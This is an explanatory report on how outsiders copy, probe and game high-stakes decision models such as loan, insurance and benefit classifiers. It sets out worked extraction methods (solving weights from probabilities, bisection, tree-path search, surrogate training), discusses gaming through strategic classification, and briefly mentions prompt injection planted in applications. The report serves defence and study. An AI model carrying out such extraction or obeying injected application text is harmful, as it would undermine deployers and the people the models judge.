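# Protecting high-stakes AI decision models from copying, probing and gaming

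## Decision models and the outsiders who copy, probe and game them

A decision model is a statistical or AI model whose output determines or strongly influences a consequential decision about a person or firm. Banks use them to grant loans and stop payments that look fraudulent. Employers use them to sort job applications, insurers to accept customers and set their premiums, and public agencies to check benefit claims. The model may be a formula with four numbers or a language model that reads a whole CV. Either way, it takes a description of a case and returns a score, a label such as "approve" or "refer to a person", or both.

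Anyone who can submit a case to a decision model and see the answer learns something about how the model decides. A competitor may use this information to build a working copy of the model, and an applicant or fraudster may find out which figures to change before applying. Organisations that run decision models try to limit what outsiders can learn, but auditors and the people the models judge have legitimate reasons to see how the models work.

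### Where decision models are in use

*2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of the financial firms surveyed had AI for fraud detection at the pilot stage or beyond, and 54% had it for credit risk modelling. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers and 58% of life insurers said they used AI or machine learning, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. Some of the life insurers already used models to approve or deny applications and to assign customers to risk classes.

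In many deployments, a person makes the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, an advance on their first payment if they need one. In 2024–25 it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, a classifier estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk score and does not know whether the model referred a request, because control cases are mixed in. The classifier is still a decision model because it determines which claimants face a human check before they receive any money.

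Colorado legislators have drawn a similar boundary in a law due to take effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Both developers and deployers have duties where the output would "materially influence a consequential decision", according to another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

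The developer builds the model and the deployer uses it to make decisions. They may be the same organisation. For example, the car and home insurers in NAIC's surveys mostly built their own pricing and underwriting models, though vendors supplied about half of the marketing models. When they are separate, the deployer usually knows the applicants and the developer knows the model, so each may find it hard to notice an attack without the other's help.

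### A small loan model

Consider a lender that scores each application on three figures:

z = 0.5 · income − 0.8 · debt ratio − 0.4 · recent credit enquiries + 0.3

Income is in units of $10,000. The debt ratio is the share of income that goes on debt payments, in tens of percentage points, so 30% enters as 3. A credit enquiry is a lender's check of the applicant's credit file. The lender approves when z is at least 0. The model also outputs a probability of repayment, 1/(1+e^−z), which is 0.5 at the approval line and rises towards 1 as z grows.

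An applicant with an income of $40,000, a debt ratio of 30% and two recent enquiries scores 2.0 − 2.4 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.9. This gives a probability of about 0.29, so the lender refuses her. Either an income of $58,000 or a debt ratio of 18.75% alone would raise her score to 0, enough for approval. Having no recent enquiries would add only 0.8, leaving her at −0.1. She can't learn any of this from a bare refusal, but she could quickly work it out if she had the formula.

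### Who the outsiders are and what they want

Most applicants only want a favourable decision, and they have one file and few chances to apply. Intermediaries such as loan brokers, credit-repair firms and CV-writing services can learn more about the model because they prepare applications for many clients and see many of the decisions. They can also sell what they learn.

Fraudsters want money that the rules would deny them, and they can return under many identities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a case from the pandemic. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that several state workforce agencies used to verify identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, or held up deepfakes or pictures of somebody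 else, to claim unemployment benefits. These methods were crude, which may be typical. In another case in the taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 built to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation prominent in the research literature.

A competitor wants the model itself. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, describes attackers who collect thousands of a model's answers and use them to train a copy at a fraction of the original cost. A paying customer can have the same motive. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that when a service charges per prediction, a user who copies the model can stop paying. A lender that rents a fraud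 score from a vendor is in that position, so the developer may have to protect the model from the deployer.

The best-known recent case of copying by competitors involves a general-purpose language model. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic attributed about sixteen million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three rival laboratories. The rivals were practising distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with permission, but it is a form of copying when done without it. The case shows that firms will put great effort into copying a valuable model, though it is weak evidence about how often anyone copies a credit or insurance model.

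Tramèr and colleagues list another motive, learning about the people in the training data. Some privacy attacks work better when the attacker has the full model, so copying it can be a first step. Researchers, journalists and auditors also send test cases to decision models, often to look for discrimination, and their queries can look just like an attacker's.

### Extraction, probing, gaming and improvement

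A query is one input submitted to a model together with the answer it returns. Extraction means using queries to build a working copy of a model or recover its parameters. A perfect extraction of the loan model would recover the numbers 0.5, −0.8, −0.4 and 0.3. For a formula this simple, a handful of queries is enough if the answers include probabilities.

Researchers call the copy a surrogate. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct. Fidelity therefore depends on which inputs are tested. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on cases resembling the training data and, separately, on points drawn evenly from the whole range of possible inputs. A thief who wants to run a rival lending business needs the first kind of agreement, while an applicant needs the surrogate to match the original only on cases close to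 her own.

Probing means querying a model to learn which inputs change its decision, without necessarily copying it. If the refused applicant reapplies with a debt ratio of 25%, then 20%, and is approved only at 15%, she learns that the cutoff lies between 15% and 20%, but she still knows nothing about the weight on income.

Gaming means changing a model's inputs to get a better decision without changing the quality the model is meant to measure, whereas improvement means changing the quality itself. Suppose the applicant borrows from her brother, clears a credit card the week before she applies, and runs the balance up again afterwards to pay him back. Her recorded debt ratio falls to 18%, z rises to 0.06, and the lender approves. If she instead pays the card off for good with two years' savings, the model receives identical inputs and z is again 0.06. The first loan is as risky as the one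 the lender refused, but the second is probably safer.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes improvement, which changes both the true attribute and the visible feature, from gaming, which changes only the visible feature. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier work in strategic classification, the mathematical study of classifiers whose subjects change their inputs in response to the rule, treated every such change as cosmetic. But coursework may prepare a student better for university, and financial discipline may make a borrower more likely to repay. Their model therefore assigns everyone who changes their features the chance of success that the original data show for people with those features, without separating improvers from gamers. This overestimates the chances of people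 whose features changed without any real improvement, and it works best where the features are real skills or credentials.

Gaming may or may not break the law. An applicant who writes $58,000 when the true figure is $40,000 commits fraud, but there is nothing wrong with waiting for old enquiries to drop off a file. If a language model reads the application, applicants can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in a document to change the model's behaviour.

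### How copying helps gaming

Live trials count against the person who makes them. If each application to the lender leaves a new enquiry on the applicant's credit file, each takes 0.4 off her next score. After three more failed attempts with otherwise unchanged figures, her score is −2.1, with a probability of about 0.11, and the lender has a record of her repeated applications. Someone with a surrogate can avoid both problems by trying thousands of combinations offline, choosing the easiest one that passes, and submitting a single application. RAND likens stolen copies to safe "training ranges" on which attackers look for weaknesses before they approach the original.

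Researchers trained a stand-in for the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint, studied the stand-in, and used what they learned to get past the real filter. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack as a demonstration, with no known use by criminals.

Copying a model makes gaming it easier, but one defence may not stop both. Gaikwad shows why with a simple fraud filter that accepts transactions whose risk score is below a secret threshold. The operator may send 30% of transactions to manual review without giving an answer. If the operator reviews the 30% closest to the threshold, a fraudster who already knows the rule can no longer get a risky transaction accepted just under the line, but each "review needed" hints to anyone who doesn't know the rule that the threshold is near. Choosing the 30% at random removes the hint but leaves 70% of borderline transactions unreviewed.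 With a single risk score, the hint matters little, because an outsider can use accept and reject answers alone to find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. For more complicated models and some patterns of input, Gaikwad proves that the hint can greatly reduce the number of queries needed.

### Where these activities sit among attacks on AI

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service (availability), making the model give wrong outputs (integrity), or extracting confidential information (privacy). Within this scheme they describe three large families of attack. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, poisoning attacks interfere with training, and privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. Model extraction counts as a privacy attack because researchers in the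 field use "privacy" to cover the model's confidentiality as well.

| Activity | Place in the NIST taxonomy | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Privacy attack | Answers to queries |
| Probing | No class of its own; a step in extraction and in evasion without inside knowledge | Answers to queries |
| Gaming | Closest to evasion | Control over their own input |
| Improvement | None | Time, money or effort |
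| Poisoning of training data | Availability or integrity attack | Influence over the data used in training |
| Theft of model files | Left to ordinary cybersecurity | A way into the systems that store them |

Gaming fits the definition of evasion only loosely. In the standard example of evasion, a model misreads a picture because of changes too small for a person to notice. A loan applicant doesn't need to hide the change from people and only needs a figure that passes whatever checks the lender makes. Evasion also produces a wrong answer by definition, so a taxonomy of attacks leaves out applicants who really improve. A lender that treated every change of input as evasion would penalize customers for doing what it wanted.

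File theft and poisoning require different access from extraction. A thief who breaks into a server and downloads the loan model gets its exact parameters without querying it, and the remedies are the same as for any stolen file. A poisoner has to influence the data the model learns from. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, which Google updated continuously with new mail. Gaming can also poison a model this way. If a lender records an undetected fraudster as a good customer and later retrains on past cases, the next model learns from the error.

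Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker sees little beyond inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Extraction gives an attacker more of this knowledge, which is why they call it "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks".

### Why high stakes make protection harder

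Secrecy is the obvious defence, and it helps protect some models. Tramèr and colleagues regard confidentiality as critical to the usefulness of a spam or fraud detector, because anyone who learns the model can often evade it. DWP follows this reasoning in its record of the advances model, where it uses the law enforcement exemption in section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act to withhold the model's architecture, the data behind it and how often it is used.

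Most decision models can be only partly secret, because applicants may be owed reasons. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that under the new Colorado law, a deployer has 30 days after an adverse outcome to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it, along with a simple way to ask about the types and sources of personal data used. A refused borrower needs at least this much to correct an error in her file. But the more exact the reason, the more an outsider can learn from it about the model's decision rule.

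Auditors need more information than applicants do. State insurance regulators may require an insurer to explain how its tools work in underwriting or claims, and as of March 2026 twelve states were piloting a common set of questions to get those explanations. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 78% of financial regulators rated explainability as critical or important to their objectives, and half of the firms had adopted methods to provide it.

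DWP's own checks show what such access can reveal. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment the department published that July, compared how often the model referred each group with how often staff then declined the advance. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff declined the referred cases at an equivalent rate for both. It also referred some age groups more often, but those referrals were less often correct. The department kept using the model and committed to retraining it. It lacked the data to test any legally protected characteristic other than age. An outside auditor who wanted to test further would need records that the department has reasons to guard.

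Finally, the deployer cannot close the service to the public, because the service exists for them. A claimant whom DWP refuses an advance may ask again, and a lender that turned away everyone with a previous refusal would lose good customers. Someone who applies in March with a debt ratio of 30% and again in June with 18% may have paid off a card or may be testing the approval cutoff for a broker, and the lender cannot tell which from the applications alone.

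## How a model is copied through its answers

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends mainly on the type of model and how much each answer contains. Copying a short formula that returns exact probabilities takes a handful of queries. Copying a neural network that returns only its decision can take a hundred thousand, and the copy will still occasionally disagree with the original.

### Solving for the parameters

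The four unknown numbers in the loan model are three weights and a constant. Anyone who sees the probability p can recover the score z by taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the four unknowns, so four well-chosen queries are enough. The easiest choice is to set every input to 0 and then raise each one to 1 in turn.

| Income | Debt ratio | Enquiries | Probability | Log-odds | Result |
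|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.574 | 0.3 | Constant: 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.8 | Income weight: 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.378 | −0.5 | Debt weight: −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.475 | −0.1 | Enquiry weight: −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 |

A copier who sees unrounded probabilities can recover the model's parameters exactly. A copier who sees them rounded to three decimal places, as in the table, gets 0.298, 0.502, −0.796 and −0.398, which is close enough to reproduce nearly every decision.

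The copier doesn't need to enter zeros, which is useful because a lender's form might reject an applicant with no income. Any four applications work if their equations are linearly independent, meaning that none follows from the other three. The refused applicant, with an income of $40,000, gets a probability of 0.289. If she changes only her income, to $50,000, she gets 0.401. Her log-odds rise from −0.9 to −0.4, which again gives a weight of 0.5.

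In general, copying a model of this form with d inputs takes d+1 queries. The copier can choose them all in advance, and the number doesn't depend on how many past loans the lender used to fit the weights. Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on logistic regressions, which have the same form as the loan model, and copied them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At the minimum price Google then set for predictions, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

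They also attacked two commercial prediction services, Amazon's and BigML's, targeting only models they had trained in their own accounts. By default, Amazon's service sorted numerical inputs into bands before applying the formula, so the researchers first had to find the edges of the bands by searching for values at which the answer changed. Even so, copying a model that classified people by income took 1,485 queries, about two and a half minutes and 15 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

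The same idea extends to small neural networks, but their equations are not linear, so the copier has to search numerically for parameters that reproduce the answers. For a network with 2,225 parameters, the copy's answers matched the original's on 98.2% of test data after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

### When the answer is only yes or no

Suppose the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse". A copier can still find the approval line by bisection. She fixes the debt ratio at 30% and the enquiries at two, and checks that an income of $40,000 fails and one of $100,000 passes. She then tries the midpoint, $70,000, which passes, so the cutoff lies between $40,000 and $70,000. Ten such halvings shrink the gap from $60,000 to less than $60. Three searches give three points on the line:

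| Debt ratio | Enquiries | Income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | $58,000 |
| 20% | 2 | $42,000 |
| 30% | 1 | $50,000 |

An applicant therefore needs $16,000 more income to offset ten more percentage points of debt ratio, and $8,000 more to offset one more enquiry. In the model's units, the line is income = 1.6 · debt ratio + 0.8 · enquiries − 0.6. The copier has used 36 queries, but would have needed only four if the model had returned probabilities. She now knows the income needed to within tens of dollars near the points she measured, and somewhat less precisely further away.

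She still doesn't know the scale of the weights, because doubling all three along with the constant gives the same approval line. The doubled model would put the refused applicant's chance of repaying at 0.14, compared with the lender's figure of 0.29. This difference matters to a competitor who wants to set interest rates by risk, but not to an applicant who only wants to be approved.

Lowd and Meek described an attack of this kind on linear classifiers in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their logistic regressions, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the attack that used probabilities.

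### Following the branches of a tree

A decision tree puts each application through a series of tests that ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. Some services also return a confidence value for the leaf, based on how well its label fitted the training cases that ended there. A tree has no smooth formula to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues devised a different attack, which uses the decision and confidence value together to identify the leaf.

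Suppose a small decision tree refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40% (confidence 0.91), then refuses anyone with an income below $30,000 (confidence 0.72), and approves the rest (confidence 0.88). The copier starts with an income of $40,000 and a debt ratio of 30%, and gets "approve, 0.88". She raises the debt ratio to its maximum and gets "refuse, 0.91", so the tree must test the debt ratio somewhere in between, and she finds the 40% cutoff by bisection. She then returns the debt ratio to 30%, lowers the income to zero and gets "refuse, 0.72", and another bisection finds the $30,000 cutoff. She repeats the procedure from each new leaf until she finds no more.

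On BigML, this attack used 1,722 queries to recover every path of a 26-leaf tree trained on German credit data. The service also accepted queries with blank inputs. The tree then stopped at the first test that needed a missing input, and the response showed which input that was. The researchers used this to cut the number of queries to 1,150, which took about ten minutes.

The attack depends on leaves having different tags. If two leaves give the same answer, a search that crosses from one to the other may show no change, and the copier misses the test that separates them. When the model returns only a bare decision, the whole tree has just two tags. Tramèr and colleagues did not test that case, but Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, ran the 2016 attack without confidence values on ten trees trained with BigML's default settings. The attack copied none of the eight classification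 trees exactly. Fidelity ranged from 95% for a nine-leaf tree that identified iris flowers to 54% for a diabetes tree with 126 leaves and two possible answers, hardly better than random guessing.

The other two trees predicted numbers, which can themselves serve as tags. The attack copied one of them perfectly with 28,088 queries. On the other, which had 235 leaves, it hit the experiment's one-hour limit, and the best copy matched only 3% of answers. An attacker with more time might have done better, but the result suggests that the easy successes of 2016 owed a lot to how much information the models' answers revealed.

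### Training a surrogate on chosen queries

A copier who doesn't know what type of model the lender uses can collect a set of applications, submit them, and train her own model on the answers. This method works on any type of model, but the number of applications she needs depends on which ones she submits.

With active learning, she uses the surrogate trained so far to pick the next queries. She trains a first surrogate on the answers to random applications. She then submits applications that the surrogate scores close to 0.5, because those are the ones whose outcomes she is least able to predict, and retrains on the answers. Suppose her first surrogate puts the cutoff for someone with a 30% debt ratio and two enquiries at $50,000. She would learn nothing from a query at $100,000, which would almost certainly return "approve", so she submits one at $50,000. It returns "refuse", and retraining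 moves the surrogate's cutoff up towards the true $58,000.

For logistic regressions that returned only decisions, Tramèr and colleagues reached over 99% agreement this way with an average of 827 queries, well under half the number the bisection attack needed. For neural networks, choosing queries carefully worked little better than choosing them at random, at the numbers of queries they tried. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of attacks on tabular data, compared two attacks that used the same explanations from the target but placed their queries differently. The new placement gave higher fidelity in 18 of 25 combinations of model and data set. The gains were most consistent for simple models such as logistic regression, while copies of trees were already close to the maximum fidelity.

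| Target | What each answer contained | Queries | Fidelity on realistic data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions | Probability | 41 on average | 100% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Logistic regressions | Decision only | 827 on average | Over 99% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Small neural networks | Probabilities | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Small neural networks | Decision only | 108,200 on average | 99.2% | Tramèr and colleagues |
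| Credit tree, 26 leaves | Decision and confidence | 1,722 | 100% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Spam tree, 207 leaves | Decision only | 3,305 | 82% | Sander and colleagues |
| Diabetes tree, 126 leaves | Decision only | 193 | 54% | Sander and colleagues |

An attacker can also copy a model with fewer queries by training on data the model hasn't answered. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) gave an attacker about 73,000 pictures of house numbers but let it submit only 250 of them to the target. The attacker trained a surrogate on the 250 answers and on its own guesses for the rest. The surrogate agreed with the target on 96.4% of test pictures, compared with 94.7% for ordinary training on 4,000 answers. A competing lender holds thousands of real applications and could try the same thing. It isn't clear how well this would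 work, because the technique relies partly on altering pictures in ways that don't change their meaning, and there is no obvious way to do that with a loan application.

### Accuracy, fidelity and exact copies

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish copiers who want accuracy from those who want fidelity. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses many self-employed people who would repay. A competitor wants accuracy, meaning a surrogate that predicts repayment well, preferably without this mistake. Someone planning to game the lender wants fidelity. She needs a surrogate that makes the same mistakes as the loan model, because that is the model she has to get past. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, which means the surrogate agrees with the model on every possible input.

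It is hard to reach that goal by training a surrogate. In one experiment, the copier had the target's own training data (small pictures of clothing), the exact details of how it was trained, and even the same random numbers used in training. The surrogate still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of test pictures and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. Without the matched random numbers, the figures were 93.4% and 60.2%. Training a large network involves many small sources of randomness, down to the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, and these affect the answers on unusual inputs. The target itself was right about 90% of the time, so the surrogate was accurate enough for a competitor to use, but it did not reliably predict the target's answers to unusual inputs.

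A copier can instead recover a network's weights directly. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If the copier changes the input steadily in one direction, the output of such a network changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, which changes the rate. Comparing the rates before and after the switch gives that unit's weights, except for their sign, which takes a further step to find. After doing this for every unit in the first layer, the copier can solve for the second layer with ordinary algebra.

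Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the service returned raw outputs to 64-bit precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports copies whose outputs were within 2^−45 of the original's on all but about one in a billion inputs. However, its method for calculating the largest possible difference worked only for small networks. Few lenders would have a reason to publish scores to that many digits, so these attacks are mathematically possible but probably not what a lender should expect.

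Some networks cannot be copied efficiently from their answers. Suppose the lender adds a rule refusing one particular combination of postcode, employer and loan purpose. If each has 100 possible values, one combination in a million triggers the rule, and a copier who submits random applications will probably need hundreds of thousands to find it. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks contain behaviour hidden in this way, and that the number of queries needed to find it grows exponentially with the network's width. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that an ordinary credit model is hard to copy.

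### How to measure a copy

Researchers use "accuracy" for different measures. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses "extraction accuracy" for how well a copy mimics the target's predictions. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) uses "accuracy" for how often the copy is correct on the original task. A reported "95% accuracy" could refer to either measure. Some researchers also compare parameters, which can make a good copy look bad. In the bisection example, the doubled weights differ from the lender's but lead to identical decisions.

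Fidelity is most often measured on test data that resemble real cases. This can make a surrogate look better than it is when one decision is much more common than the other. If the lender approves 80% of applications, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 80%, and a surrogate with a fidelity of 95% could still be wrong about a quarter of refusals. Most real cases may also lie far from the approval line, as Tramèr and colleagues found for several of their models, so a surrogate can do well on them while putting the line in the wrong place. Anyone worried about gaming should therefore measure fidelity separately on borderline applications.

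Testing on points drawn evenly from all possible inputs avoids some of these problems. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, recommend it when researchers claim to have recovered a whole model, since ordinary test data can miss entire branches of a tree. But it can overstate or understate how well a copy works on real inputs. In the 2016 experiments, one copy of a spam-detection tree agreed with the original on 100% of uniformly drawn inputs but only 87.2% of real emails. Real emails probably cluster in a small part of the input space, where the tree had many fine branches that random points rarely reached. The clothing surrogates' 60% on random inputs understated their quality, because those inputs were pictures of pure noise, which no customer would submit. A similarly low figure could reassure a lender even if the surrogate was excellent on real applications.

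The third measure is fidelity against the number of queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve, because a single final figure can hide whether a method saved ten queries or millions. They also want researchers to state what counts as a query, since a request for an explanation may cause the service to run the model many times. Oliynyk and colleagues add that queries used to check the surrogate should count too. They say the total means little without some indication of how difficult the target was, and suggest comparing it with the size of the target's training set. For example, copying the German credit tree took 1,150 queries, but its data set had only 1,000 records. A competitor with a thousand completed loans of its own could have trained a similar model without copying anything.

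Comparing curves from different papers is harder still, because few papers make the same assumptions about the attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knew: the type of data, the detail in the answers and the design of the target. The largest group with matching assumptions contained at most 11 papers. Almost half of the 97 papers they gathered on copying a model's behaviour concerned image classifiers, and work on other kinds of data was scattered. There is therefore less evidence on the tabular models that lenders and insurers use than the size of the field suggests.

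### What makes copying hard

A large number of inputs gives a model only limited protection against copying. For a formula like the loan model's, the copier needs one extra query for each extra input if she sees probabilities, or one extra bisection if she doesn't. Trees take more queries to copy. Sander and colleagues report that the worst-case number of queries for the 2016 attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to the square of the number of leaves, so a tree with ten times as many leaves could take a hundred times as many queries.

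Large ensembles, which average the answers of many trees, should be even harder to copy. A change in the average could come from any of thousands of tests, so the score no longer identifies the path an input took through a tree. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would resist copying but did not test any. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) has since shown that tree ensembles can be copied exactly when the service also states the smallest change to the input that would have altered each decision. An ensemble that returns only decisions is still hard to copy, but a lender that also gives out these smallest changes shouldn't rely on the ensemble alone for protection.

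Copiers also need realistic inputs. In an experiment in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the copier's data did not match the target's. The clone was right 34.69% of the time, compared with 85.72% for the target, even though the target had returned probabilities. Such a copy would be useless to a rival lender, although the survey counts this result as recovering meaningful behaviour.

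Probably the most important obstacle for outsiders is that the deployer often fetches part of the input itself. Suppose the lender takes the applicant's income from the form but gets her debt ratio and enquiries from a credit bureau, so she can vary only the income. If she sees probabilities, she can use two queries with different incomes to work out the income weight, 0.5, and the combined effect of everything else, which is −2.9 in her case. She can't divide the −2.9 between her debts, her enquiries and the constant. A broker can, using four equations from four clients with sufficiently different files, provided that the clients share their credit records and the broker knows which entries the lender uses.

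Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not know a model's inputs, which are usually harder to infer than its possible outputs. Their preliminary checks suggested that this would not stop an attack, but they left a proper study to later work. Their experiments used images, where the attacker supplies the entire input, so the results provide little evidence about a lender that scores people on bureau data those people never see.

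### Laboratory budgets and real access

In a review, Oliynyk and colleagues found that most experiments on image classifiers used fewer than 50,000 queries, very often between 10,000 and 50,000. Attacks that used no real images often took more than a million. The reviewers warn that query limits on real services may make the attacks with the most queries infeasible.

Nearly all of these query counts are out of reach for an individual applicant. Even the 36 queries in the bisection example would add 36 enquiries to her credit file and take 14.4 points off her score, so the later refusals would mostly reflect those enquiries. A job applicant may get one answer per vacancy, weeks after applying, and a copier who wanted 1,000 answers from an employer would have to invent 1,000 plausible candidates. But if a lender or insurer also offers online quotes that leave no mark on the customer's file,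 come from the same model and let the customer type in every figure, a few hundred queries might take an afternoon.

Business customers have far better access. A lender that rents a credit model and submits 500 applications each working day makes 10,000 queries in four weeks and 50,000 in twenty through normal use. Its queries are real applications, which are the best data for training a surrogate. An employer that subscribes to CV-screening software has similar access and can upload whatever it likes. These customers can realistically make as many queries as laboratory attacks use, and they have a financial reason to copy the model, because they could then stop paying for it.

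Attackers with limited access can combine the answers they collect through many accounts. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, analyse copiers who train on a generative model's answers in this way. With K accounts making T queries each, the gap between the copy's error on the collected data and its error on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Fifty accounts with 200 queries each are therefore as useful as one account with 10,000, and each looks much more like an ordinary customer. RAND rates extraction as low to moderate in difficulty where a service has no access controls or query limits, a condition that fits a vendor's open interface better than a lender's application form.

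Gaming a model may require a much less complete copy than any of these budgets imply. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which copies with only about 80% fidelity were enough to design inputs that also fooled the original.

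## How people change their inputs to win a decision

A loan applicant who has learned how a decision model works must still decide whether changing her inputs is worth the money or effort. Strategic classification treats her choice and the lender's choice of decision rule as moves in a game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) proposed the version that most later work builds on.

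### The game

The decision-maker moves first by announcing a rule f, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. A person with features x then chooses new features x′ to make this quantity as large as possible:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here x is the set of figures she starts with, x′ is the set she submits, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x to x′, in the same units as f. Submitting x unchanged has zero cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so she changes her figures only if the rule would reject x and would accept some x′ with a cost below 2. Her best response is then the accepted x′ with the lowest cost.

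The decision-maker wants to accept the people who deserve it on their original features. If h(x) is the correct decision for someone who starts at x, the decision-maker's payoff is the share of people for whom f(x′) = h(x). The decision-maker commits to the f with the highest payoff, knowing that everyone will then give their best response. Economists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Because h depends on x and not on x′, the model treats every change as gaming. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows the costs and that applicants know the rule. Hardt and colleagues assumed a public rule partly because secret rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

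### Gaming the loan model

Suppose approval is worth $1,000 to the refused applicant, who scores −0.9, and temporarily hiding 10 points of her debt ratio costs $400 in fees and trouble. To be approved, she needs to cut her recorded ratio by 11.25 points, from 30% to 18.75%, which costs $450. She gets the loan and comes out $550 ahead, but her chance of repaying is still 0.29.

At this price, hiding more than 25 points would cost more than the loan is worth, so nobody would do it. Each 10 points hidden add 0.8 to z, so 25 points add 2.0, and anyone with enough debt to hide can pass a bar of 0 from a starting score as low as −2.0. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, for linear models with costs of this kind, the most that gaming can add to a score is the benefit of approval times the highest ratio of weight to cost, which here is 1,000 × 0.08/40 = 2.0. If inflating her income by $10,000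 cost the applicant $500, each dollar spent on income would add half as much to her score as a dollar spent on hiding debt, so she would leave her income alone.

The lender's best reply is to raise the bar by the same amount, to z = 2.0. An applicant who starts just below 0 would now have to spend over $1,000 to reach the bar and gives up, while one who starts just above 0 can reach it for slightly less. If all applicants have enough debt to hide, the lender approves the same people it would have approved at a bar of 0 if no one gamed the model.

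Some applicants who deserve a loan now have to pay to get one. An honest applicant with an income of $60,000, a debt ratio of 30% and one recent enquiry scores 0.5 and deserves the loan, but to get it she must hide 18.75 percentage points of her debt ratio, which costs her $750.

| Approval bar | Lowest starting score that can pass | Refused applicant (−0.9) | Honest applicant (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
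| 0 | −2.0 | Pays $450, gets the loan | Pays nothing |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | Pays $950, gets the loan | Pays $250 |
| 2.0 | 0 | Would need $1,450, gives up | Pays $750 |

Careful borrowers can do even worse. Someone who earns $30,000, with a debt ratio of 10% and no enquiries, scores 1.0, which makes her a better risk than the honest applicant in the table. If debt is the only figure she can change, hiding all of it raises her score only to 1.8, and the lender still refuses her.

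### Who pays for a stricter rule

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the least money or effort a qualified person would need to get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. They prove that a decision-maker can't be more accurate than the rule that ignores gaming without increasing this burden. The proof assumes that features which predict a better outcome always take more money or effort to reach, and that moving to worse ones takes none. Under these assumptions, any rule works like a cutoff on the predicted chance of a good outcome. Raising the cutoff keeps out more people who game the rule, but qualified people below it also have to do more to reach it.

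The lender could set the bar below 2.0. At 1.0 it would accept some bad risks, but the honest applicant would pay $250 instead of $750. Milli and colleagues argue that the right point between the extremes depends on the setting. One of their examples is an organisation that distributes aid after a disaster. A strict rule would place a heavy burden on people who need help, while a lax one would let others game the rule and use up money meant for those people.

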